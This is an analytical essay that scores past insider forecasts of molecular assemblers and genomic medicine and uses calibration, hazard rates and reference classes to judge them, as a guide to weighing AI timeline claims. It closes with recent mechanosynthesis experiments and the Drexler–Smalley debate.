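# How well insiders forecast molecular manufacturing and the genomic revolution, and what their record says about AI timelines

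## How to judge a forecast that a technology will arrive by a certain date

In the 1980s and 1990s, people working on two young technologies published forecasts of what those technologies would do and when. One was molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom. The other was the sequencing of the human genome, which biologists expected to change how doctors predict, prevent and treat disease. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. That comparison can help readers decide how far to believe the people who build artificial intelligence, who now publish dates for when it will match the best human experts.

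All these forecasters are insiders, meaning they work on the technology or run a programme to develop it. Insiders usually know the obstacles better than outside commentators do, but they also usually have more to gain from an optimistic forecast. It is hard to tell whether their knowledge or their incentive matters more without a fair way to score forecasts.

### The two technologies

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed building of large products by machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer Eric Drexler outlined it in a technical paper, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), and then for general readers in a book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler pointed out that factories handle atoms in bulk, and that even the microchips of the day had trillions of atoms in each transistor. Chemists mostly stir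 molecules together and let them collide, so they have little control over where a small molecule attaches to a large one. The proposal centres on a molecule-sized machine called a molecular assembler, which would hold the large molecule, bring the small one against a chosen spot so that a bond formed there, and repeat the operation under the control of a program. This kind of bond-making is called mechanosynthesis. Assemblers could make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler expected the technology to yield diamond fibre fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium, and a mechanical computer the size of a bacterium.

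The human genome is the full set of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters long, and sequencing it means reading those letters in order. A committee of scientists argued for a dedicated project, at $200 million a year, in the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). Doctors then knew of more than 3,000 inherited disorders, and researchers had found the responsible gene for fewer than 3% of them. The committee expected a map and a sequence to speed up the search greatly. Once researchers had the genes, doctors could test patients, unborn children and healthy carriers, watch people with an inherited risk of cancer more closely, and perhaps treat some disorders by gene therapy, which alters the genes in a patient's cells. The committee thought a more complicated version of the same search would work for common conditions such as diabetes and schizophrenia,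 in which several genes may play a part. Francis Collins, who directed the project that followed, later described the wider goal of genomic medicine (the use of a patient's DNA to predict, prevent or treat disease) in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, written with McKusick and Jegalian. In their account, family doctors would explain genetic risks to healthy people and choose drugs to suit a patient's genes.

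### What a forecaster has to write down

A dated forecast has up to four parts that someone can check later: the event, the date, the probability and any condition. Few forecasters supply all four. The British mathematician I. J. Good came close in 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found while reviewing old AI forecasts. Good predicted "a really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The forecast was conditional on people building such a thing within a hundred years at all, which Good called "odds on", or better than even. But Good gave no probability for the range itself and no test of "really useful".

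A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first, such as the arrival of a large research budget. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, calculated that factories would be patterning single atoms in about 40 years if chipmakers kept halving their smallest features about every five years. If the halving stops, the forecast no longer applies, so it is not wrong. Because forecasters can use conditions as an excuse, a fair scorer will accept only those stated in advance. Some scorers ignore even those. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 forecasts that various writers had made in the 1990s about the year 2020. Where a writer had said that a technology might be available if research went well, the paper scored the forecast as if it said the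 technology would be available. This makes the scoring manageable, but it holds some writers to a stronger claim than they made.

Resolution criteria are the written test that decides whether a forecast came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of forecasts with and without such a test. One from 1977 was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and anyone with the figures can mark it right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another from 1964 was that there would be "wide access" to a central data store by 1991. Whether that came true on time depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

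Public promises are usually even less specific. When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (Clinton 2000, *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*). He gave no date, so the forecast cannot be shown to have failed in any given year.

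### What a missed date proves

A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose that in 1990 an engineer at a battery company gives a 50% chance that a new kind of battery will be on sale by the end of 2000, and a 90% chance that it will be on sale by the end of 2010. If the battery is not on sale by the end of 2000, that doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because even a forecaster whose 50% estimates are exactly right will see half of those dates pass without the event. If the battery is still not on sale at the end of 2010, an outcome the engineer gave a 10% chance has occurred.

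A missed 90% date is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than a missed median. An investor might start out giving equal odds to two views: that the engineer's probabilities are accurate, and that the engineer is overconfident, so that events happen only half as often as the engineer expects. An accurate engineer would miss the 2000 date, the median, with probability 0.50, and an overconfident one with probability 0.75. After that miss, the investor should raise the chance of overconfidence from 50% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50), or 60%. For the 2010 date, which the engineer gave 90%, the probabilities of a miss are 0.10 and 0.55, and the same calculation, again starting from 50%, gives about 85%.

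Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Muehlhauser notes that a person whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and poorly calibrated if they claimed 90%. Most of the old long-range forecasts in Muehlhauser's review came with no probability, or with words like "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently. A range given without a probability, such as the ten to fifty years Drexler gave in 1986, has the same problem.

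Many missed median dates can together be strong evidence that forecasters are poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, the chance of a technology failing to arrive by its median date in ten independent cases would be about one in a thousand. But forecasts of a single technology are seldom independent, since the people who make them read the same papers and talk to each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection of AI forecasts came from three groups of people.

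After a miss, the forecaster still has to say what happens next. A useful measure for this is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. The battery engineer's figures imply a hazard rate of about 7% a year in the 1990s and about 15% in the decade after. If the rate stays at 7%, the median date is always about ten years away, so forecasters can repeat "ten years" for decades without contradicting themselves. But they should treat the wait as evidence about the rate. At 7% a year, the chance of going 40 years without success would be only about 6%, so a wait that long makes a lower rate much more plausible.

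Forecasters disagree about how much lower. Laplace's rule, a formula from probability theory, sets the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without success. That is about 8% after ten years and 2% after forty, but it is 50% in the first year, which is absurdly high for almost any ambitious technology. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on when AI will reach general human-level ability, Tom Davidson found severe problems with applying the rule directly. He replaced it with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the first-year chance on other grounds. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains that this model treats each calendar year as one more attempt.

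### Two places to get a probability from

A forecaster who takes the inside view builds the forecast from the details of the case, such as the plan, the progress so far, and the known obstacles. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside at first and asking how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the inside and outside views with Amos Tversky, learned the difference while helping to write a textbook. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he says the team had worked for about a year when each member wrote down how much longer a full draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long other teams had taken from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years.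 Kahneman's team took eight years. If four teams in ten never finish, half of all teams are done only when five-sixths of the finishers are, which puts the median near the top of the seven-to-ten-year range.

Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. The expert's behaviour is more telling, because this insider knew the other teams' record and still guessed about two years, like everybody else.

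The outside view also has a weakness, because the forecaster must choose a reference class. Genome sequencing could be classed with large engineering projects or with new medical treatments, which have different histories. For a machine with no close precedent, such as an assembler, a forecaster can defend several classes and get a different date from each.

### Four kinds of arrival

Much confusion about whether a technology is late comes from the word "arrive", which can mean that the technology has been shown possible in principle, works in a laboratory, is on sale, or has changed most people's lives. These events are often decades apart, and a forecaster who doesn't distinguish them may be right about one and badly wrong about another.

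Drexler argues that assemblers are possible in principle because living cells already contain molecular machines that do basic jobs, and parts that do basic jobs can combine into complex machines. Someone can accept this argument and still have no idea when assemblers will arrive. The National Research Council's 2006 review points out that a calculation can show that a chemical structure would be stable, and so could exist, without showing how to build it. Advocates of the technology also knew that the argument did not provide a date. A chapter on the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* page, written for a general audience, calls the timetable for nanotechnology unpredictable and asks whether it will take ten years, fifty or a hundred.

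A technology can take just as long to go from sale to widespread effect. By the mid-1980s the drug company Eli Lilly was selling human insulin made with genetically engineered bacteria, but most people's lives went on as before.

Scorers also have to choose among these events. Kott and Perconti marked a forecast as true once a complete system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, in any advanced country. William Halal, whose work they describe, waited until a technology reached 30% adoption in industrialised countries. The same forecast could therefore be right by Kott and Perconti's standard and wrong by Halal's.

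### The selection problem

Molecular manufacturing and genomic medicine make good cautionary tales because they were late, so they can't show how often insiders are wrong in general. That error rate has to come from forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. Suppose a hundred perfectly calibrated insiders, each in a different field, name a date with 90% confidence. About ten of the dates will pass without the event. A historian who writes only about those ten technologies will report that every expert was overconfident, and readers won't learn about the other ninety. Late technologies can still show how particular forecasters went wrong, including which obstacles they overlooked and which warnings they had.

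Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting fail this test, because optimists list old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists list embarrassing ones. The software engineer Dan Luu tried to do better by scoring the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Those with enough clear predictions to score got between 3% and 10% of them right. Luu then added several successful forecasters from memory for contrast, and acknowledged that this introduced bias. The futurists were mostly commentators on other people's fields, so their scores are weak evidence of how well insiders forecast.

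Broader collections of forecasts give mixed results. Kott and Perconti judged the accuracy of their 81 military forecasts "quite high", with forecasts of information technologies doing much better than those of technologies meant to produce physical effects. They also cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80% of those on computing and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. A larger study by Fye and colleagues, which they also cite, found much lower success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to fall within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it came. Kott and Perconti also excluded forecasts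 too vague to assess, and their sources included a magazine-style survey, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer, so their result is not a success rate for insiders.

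## What insiders predicted about molecular assemblers

As of December 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler. Drexler and others have published predicted dates for one, or for its effects, since the mid-1980s, and most of those dates have passed. Some forecasters meant a working machine in a laboratory, while others meant products on sale or a transformed economy. Hardly any gave a probability.

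### Ten to fifty years

After arguing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that assemblers were feasible, Drexler wrote that "these developments will sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. The first working assembler would have to come years earlier. He thought the arrival of assemblers "almost inevitable" unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls stopped the work. He guessed that machines able to repair cells and revive people preserved at low temperature would take longer, arriving in three to ten decades, or between 2016 and 2086.

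The ten-to-fifty-year range has almost ten years left, so the forecast has not failed, but the wait so far is some evidence against it. A reader in 1986 who thought assemblers were equally likely to arrive at any time from 1996 to 2036 would have put the chance of still not having them in late 2026 at a little under one in four.

Drexler also warned readers against dates of this kind. He argued that natural law fixes what engineers can eventually build, so the limits of technology are predictable, but the speed of progress toward them is not. His example was the space shuttle, which was clearly possible and still came years late and billions of dollars over its estimates. The economist Robin Hanson later used the same point against Drexler. *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013) praises the physics but notes that it is little help in predicting speed. The physics would be just as true if technology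 kept growing at today's rate for a few centuries before reaching the limits Drexler described, or if growth fell to a tenth of that rate and continued for millennia. The forecast of ten to fifty years must therefore have come from something other than physics.

Drexler's forecasts for molecular technology relied partly on computer automation that had not yet been developed, so delays in automation could also delay molecular technology. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk to a life-extension meeting, he said that automated design and robotics would begin to shorten engineering projects drastically in about "20 years, plus or minus 10". That estimate was for automated engineering, not assemblers, but he expected the speed-up to hasten molecular technology too. He thought that by the time cell repair machines existed, automated systems would be doing engineering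 about a million times faster than people.

Recent progress in biology also encouraged predictions of early dates, and insiders had been, if anything, too cautious about that progress. In 1983 William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech asked how long it would take to design an enzyme from scratch. "Ten, fifteen years?" he wrote, and answered that it might be less. Five years later William DeGrado and colleagues at the chemical company DuPont designed a protein from scratch. Designing a protein that folds as planned is easier than designing a working enzyme, so this did not quite settle Rastetter's question. Still, Drexler wrote in a 1990 afterword that progress had been faster than his book might suggest. He also cited IBM's work with the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that moves a needle over a surface with atomic precision. IBM researchers had used one in 1989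 to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

Drexler had reason to shorten his estimate a little on this news. But the milestones only showed how fast the early steps were going, and chemists and physicists already had their own reasons to take those steps. Building an assembler also required tools that could hold highly reactive molecules and place them precisely in three dimensions, and Drexler acknowledged in 1992 that such tools did not exist.

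Few people checked the forecast at the time. The book had two major reviews. In *Technology Review*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that the wait would be under fifty years. The *New York Times* reviewer expected a long wait, because evolution took about two billion years to get from the first cells to a nerve cell. That prediction has held up better so far, although the argument for it was weak, since engineers do not have to wait for random mutations.

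### Fifteen years

On June 26, 1992, Drexler testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Gore asked what advances people should expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of federal and private support that biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler called this one of the hardest questions in the field. He said he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not "the rate of progress of a research program". According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he then gave his usual answer, that 15 years "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

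The fifteen years ended in 2007 without any such applications. How badly the forecast missed depends partly on whether Drexler was assuming the budget Gore had named. He introduced the forecast as his common answer, which suggests that he had no particular budget in mind. But he gave it just after Gore named one, and no programme of that kind for assemblers followed.

Drexler's wording matters even more, because people say that something would not surprise them when they give it one chance in four, or even less. If Drexler meant 25%, he thought a miss three times as likely as a hit, and the outcome hardly counts against him. It counts more if he meant 60%. He said only that it might happen in 15 years, but many listeners will have heard a promise. The magazine's account describes a newborn child reaching adolescence as poverty, disease and physical labour disappear, and adds, "And all of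 it would happen in 15 years!"

He explained where the number came from in an interview the same year. As Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology Separating Myth From Reality*, records, he built it up in stages:

- Researchers would start from the atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a fine tip, and attach a molecule to the tip that could grip other molecules. A crude prototype would take a few months, and a capable system perhaps five years.
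- That system could build machines with about a hundred moving parts, which would do molecular construction themselves. Over several more years, engineers would learn to make useful quantities of increasingly complex products with them.
- Another five years, with large sums of money by then flowing in, could lead to advanced molecular manufacturing.

The total was fifteen years, which leaves about five for the middle stage. Drexler added that he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number".

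He was right not to, because adding up the stages gives too early a date even when the estimate for each is fair. A five-year stage can finish at most five years early, but it can overrun by ten or twenty. If each of the three stages has a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of taking five years or less, the chance of finishing all three within fifteen years is only about 34%, and the median for the whole project is about 19 years. The calculation also assumes that Drexler's list of stages was complete and that every stage was possible.

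In the same interview, Drexler defended setting ambitious goals even when they are missed. A five-year Japanese project had aimed to build intelligent, self-repairing molecular systems and ended without any. Drexler thought the goal had still led the researchers to spend their money better. He may well be right, but a date that a research leader chooses to inspire people is a poor guide for planning.

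### The *Wired* panel of 1995

Drexler's next forecasts gave later dates. In 1993 he told *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", a prediction recorded in Elon University's database of old forecasts. He expected devices to shrink to molecular size, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. No pocket device of 2015 came close to that. The forecast was about device size and did not mention assemblers.

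In August 1995, *Wired* published five people's predictions of when the first molecular assembler would arrive. The chemist Richard Smalley predicted 2000, the chemist Robert Birge 2005, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015, and the materials scientist Donald Brenner 2025. The mean was 2011.

Drexler had more to gain from an early assembler than anyone else on the panel, yet only Brenner predicted a later date. The earliest date came from Smalley, a discoverer of the buckyball, a football-shaped carbon molecule. He had told *Reason*'s writer that he was a fan of Drexler's and had given Drexler's books to his university's governors, but he later became the best-known critic of assemblers. The panel's dates don't fit a simple story in which insiders predict early dates to promote their own work.

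In 1992 Drexler spoke of large-scale applications by 2007, but three years later he put the first assembler, which would have to come before those applications, in 2015. Most likely, 2007 was an early date that he thought possible, and 2015 was closer to his best guess.

To compare the panel's forecasts with what happened, a scorer has to supply the missing probabilities. The simplest way is to treat each date as a median and assume a constant hazard rate from 1995. If a forecaster's date lies *m* years after 1995, the chance of still having no assembler after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/*m*). Drexler's date was 20 years ahead and 31 years have passed, so his forecast implies a chance of (1/2)^(31/20), or about 34%, that there would still be no assembler.

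| Forecaster | Date given in 1995 | Implied chance of arrival each year | Implied chance of no assembler by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 12.9% | 1% |
| Birge | 2005 | 6.7% | 12% |
| Hall | 2010 | 4.5% | 24% |
| Drexler | 2015 | 3.4% | 34% |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2.3% | 49% |

Only Smalley's forecast is plainly bad. Birge's is poor. Brenner's median date passed so recently that his forecast implied a nearly even chance that assemblers would not exist yet.

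The five members of the panel all forecast the same technology. Once 2025 had passed without an assembler, the four earlier dates could not have been right, so the four earlier misses add nothing to the evidence that development took longer than expected. The product of the five chances, about one in 16,000, would show that the panel was hopelessly overconfident only if each member had forecast a different, unconnected technology.

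Averaging the five forecasts gives a better summary. A reader in 1995 who trusted all five forecasters equally would have given a 24% chance that no assembler would exist by now. None does, which is mild evidence that the panel as a whole was too optimistic. The outcome is stronger evidence about which forecasters to trust. The reader, who started with 20% of their trust in each, should now put about 41% in Brenner, 28% in Drexler and 1% in Smalley.

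These figures depend on a constant hazard rate, which favors the forecasters. It makes an assembler as likely in the first year as in any later one. Anyone with a plan in stages, like Drexler's, would expect almost no chance at first and a growing chance later. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily, Drexler's figure falls from 34% to 19%, Hall's from 24% to 5%, and the panel's average from 24% to 14%, while Brenner's hardly changes.

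Another assumption has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that an assembler will eventually be built, but a single predicted year doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought it was that assemblers are impossible. Suppose Drexler's 2015 was a median assuming they can be built, and a cautious reader added a 30% chance that they can't. The chance of having no assembler by now would then rise from 34% to 54%.

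### Dates that moved

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20 and later one of the most prominent writers on the dangers of AI, guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to destroy humanity unless someone built a superintelligent AI first. He did not work on nanotechnology himself, but he followed the insiders closely and believed that Drexler was then giving a rough figure of 2013.

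*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the passage at length. Yudkowsky remembered a graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate, which reached the size of atoms around 2035. He dismissed the graph because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and IBM's arrangement of xenon atoms, and because physicists had since made an "artificial atom", which he called the surest sign that nanotechnology was close. The artificial atom was a space inside a crystal where physicists at Bell Labs could trap a chosen number of electrons, and it did not help anyone place a real atom. Yudkowsky gave up a slow trend in favour of exciting news, some of which had little to do with when nanotechnology would arrive.

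Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, uses the episode to argue that readers should not defer to Yudkowsky's very confident warnings about AI. He admits that he chose his examples because they were bad and that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would look better. Yudkowsky has also disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel thinks the forecast still counts because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject, and because his later view of AI also predicts near-certain catastrophe from a technology about to arrive. He adds that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly explained why he had been slow to see the danger of AI and did not discuss his overconfident dates. That complaint is fair, but a single forecast made at 20 is weak evidence about anyone's judgement two decades later.

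The clearest example of a postponed forecast comes from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in December 2002 to prepare governments for molecular manufacturing. Its forecasts are unusually easy to score because it attached a degree of confidence to each date. *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) reports that the group at first thought molecular manufacturing could arrive by 2010, would probably arrive by 2015 and would "almost certainly" arrive by 2020. By early 2008 it had changed these dates to 2010–2015, 2015–2020 and 2020–2025, and Treder acknowledged a slip of about five years.

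The centre's first dates, published in 2003, were 7, 12 and 17 years away, and the ends of its new ranges in 2008 were again exactly 7, 12 and 17 years away. Treder wrote that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to perhaps around 2030, so the two sides were converging and uncertainty was falling. He did not treat the centre's slipping dates as a warning, but a group whose dates move back by a year every year has learned nothing to suggest that the event is getting closer, even if its critics now expect it sooner than they did.

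The last of the revised dates has now passed too. If "almost certainly" means 95%, this miss is much stronger evidence than anything in the *Wired* table. It should raise the chance that the centre was overconfident from 50% to about 91%, by the same calculation as for the battery engineer.

The centre also had a non-commercial reason to prefer early dates. Treder wrote that unless the centre could show that the matter was urgent, its other positions might be of academic interest only. People who warn about a technology need it to be near as much as people who sell it do. Drexler's position was similar. In his 1985 talk he said that he would rather see assemblers later than sooner, and that in 1982 he had kept quiet about the scanning tunnelling microscope because he feared it might be a shortcut to them.

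Phoenix, the centre's director of research, was more careful when writing alone. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises an article of his from August of that year, in which he had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would come within three decades and thought it might take as little as ten years. This view is consistent with the centre's, since anyone almost certain that the technology would come by 2020 must be at least as certain that it would come by 2033. The ten years ended in 2013, but his main forecast runs until 2033 and can still come true, whereas the centre's 2020 date has passed.

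The inventor Ray Kurzweil, another outside commentator, endorsed the twentieth-anniversary edition of Drexler's book in 2006. He wrote that the way to cheap molecular manufacturing was now clearly visible "over the next couple of decades", a period that ends about now. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) was less definite than he had been in the 1990s, writing that such abilities "may arrive sooner than most would expect", which is too vague to score.

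### Later estimates

By 2015 Drexler had changed his forecast. Open Philanthropy interviewed him that January as part of its study of the risks of atomically precise manufacturing. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, took part as a scientific adviser. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), record that Drexler did not expect desktop factories of the kind he had described within ten years, but thought a well-organised and properly focused research effort might produce them in that time.

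Drexler's two forecasts need separate scores. He was right not to expect a factory by January 2025. His conditional forecast can't be scored, because nobody mounted the effort it depended on. The two are easy to confuse in a summary. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (June 2015) reports that Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines of the five people interviewed, and that both thought the technology might be possible within a decade given substantial investment and agreement about how to proceed. A hurried reader could conclude that Drexler had forecast it for 2025, although he had told his interviewers that he did not expect it by then.

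The other three, the physicists Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones and the MIT scientist Adam Marblestone, thought that a version powerful enough to change society was further off. But the people interviewed agreed that, unless a government developed the technology in secret, it would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely.

In 2013 the British science historian James Burke predicted that machines able to make almost anything from atoms would be common by 2042, a prediction the Foresight Institute has publicised. Ben Snodin, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is far more doubtful. Around 2022 he guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, though he stresses that the figure is unstable.

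Spread over 18 years, this probability comes to between 0.2% and 0.3% a year, roughly a tenth of the rate implied by the forecast from Brenner, the most cautious member of the *Wired* panel. The long wait alone doesn't explain so low an estimate, since Laplace's rule, counting the years without success from 1986, would give about a 33% chance of arrival between 2022 and 2040.

Much of the difference may arise because most of the earlier forecasters gave dates that didn't account for the chance that advanced nanotechnology is impossible. Snodin puts the chance that it is possible even in principle at between 20% and 70%. Dividing a 4.5% chance that it arrives by 2040 by those figures gives a 6% to 23% chance if it can be built at all. 80,000 Hours adds that automated scientific research could shorten the wait considerably, so Snodin's estimate, like Drexler's in 1985, depends partly on a forecast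 about computers.

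## Why molecular assemblers did not arrive

Researchers can now do part of what an assembler would have to do by itself, but slowly and a few atoms at a time. An assembler needs molecular tools that each carry out one chosen reaction, an arm steady enough to aim them, and an error rate low enough for thousands of operations in a row. A factory would need enormous numbers of assemblers working at once, and somebody would have to build the first one without an assembler. So far, laboratories have working tools and can aim them in extreme cold.

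### From one bond to a factory

The newest results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two longtime advocates of assemblers.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope scans a flat surface with a metal needle, and the operator seldom knows exactly which atoms are at the needle's tip. This makes controlled chemistry difficult because those atoms take part in the reaction. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed arrangement, with a flat silicon chip in place of the needle and tall molecules scattered on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip and can also react with it.

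To turn a molecule into a tool, the researchers raise the voltage until an iodine atom comes off its top, exposing a highly reactive pair of carbon atoms. They line the pair up with a chosen atom on the chip, set the voltage to zero, and push the two sides together, going 50 picometres (about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond) deeper on each attempt. The first experiments targeted a hydrogen atom. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, more than forty times the thermal energy at room temperature, keeps the hydrogen on the silicon. As the gap closes, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen moves to the carbon.

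The company's tools can also place atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing nine carbon pairs in an X. It also reports adding pairs to others already in place, making four-carbon chains of a kind nobody had reported before. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports removing silicon atoms from the chip, about ten of them in the largest pattern.

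| Operation | Experiment | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 (84%) |
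| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom at 4 kelvin | Blue and colleagues | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom at 77 kelvin | Blue and colleagues | 100 of 100 |

These rates are impressive for chemistry on single atoms, but a factory would need far better ones. The four steps that build a pair of four-carbon chains would all succeed only about 70% of the time. A part that took 10,000 steps would need an error rate of about one in 14,000 per step to come out right half the time. Even a perfect score in 100 trials is weak evidence of such a low rate, since a tool that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. A machine that can find and repair its mistakes can tolerate more of them. Blue and colleagues made a start on this by picking up stray silicon atoms that a tool had left on the surface.

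Heat also makes any arm shake. The typical displacement is √(*kT*/*s*), where *kT* is the thermal energy and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. An arm a hundred times softer moves by 0.2 nanometres, enough to hit the wrong atom. Cooling to 4 kelvin reduces the shaking almost ninefold, but cooling to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, only halves it. The hundred successes at 77 kelvin are therefore the more encouraging result for building a practical machine.

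Speed is a much bigger gap. Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, proposed devices that would each perform more than a million operations a second and together assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation placed one atom, finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at a million operations a second. CBN's researchers work on one site at a time and stop to take a new image after each attempt. Each tool is a molecule that delivers a single pair of carbon atoms, and then the researchers move to a fresh one, made by ordinary chemistry. They do not yet have a machine that could reload its own tools or build the next machine.

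Drexler prefers to start instead with machines made of protein or DNA that assemble themselves in water. Open Philanthropy's notes of its 2015 conversation with him describe a kind of molecular printer. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre and uncover chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks floating in the water would attach. The printer would be too soft to position small molecules, but it could build stiffer machines, which would build still stiffer ones, until they no longer needed the water.

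Biologists have made some of the parts. By 2006 they had fitted a rotary protein motor with a chemical switch, so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Protein design has since advanced so far that David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But researchers can still only guess how to get from soft machines to hard ones. Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would do this, though he could not rule it out.

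### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who in 1995 had expected an assembler by 2000, changed his mind in stages. In a passage posted to a mailing list by Bishop (1997), in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, Smalley wrote that Drexler's mechanical picture "almost certainly will work" above the scale of one nanometre, but he worried about the cubic nanometre in which the reaction happens. By September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his answer to how soon assemblers would arrive was "never".

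Smalley gave two reasons, which he called the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems. Finney (2001) quoted both at length in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. The fat fingers problem is that how an atom bonds depends on all the atoms around it, so a machine inserting one atom would have to control the others as well, each with its own manipulator. The manipulators' fingers are themselves made of atoms, and so many would not fit in a space one nanometre across. The sticky fingers problem is that an atom would stick to the finger that carried it, so the machine often could not release it in the right place.

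Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters, in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring one reactive molecule up to another, and the remaining atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes do this, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. Freitas and Merkle also used the ribosome to answer the sticky fingers problem, arguing in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that if stickiness were a fundamental barrier, no set of reactions could produce a useful range of precise molecules, yet the ribosome produces such a range.

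Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but replied that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel or most other modern industrial materials. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. He also asked how the machine would detect damaged enzymes and correct its errors.

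Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and keeping the molecules apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed near the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent. He treated damage and errors as ordinary engineering problems, with solutions such as computer control and spare components. He expected well-chosen reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

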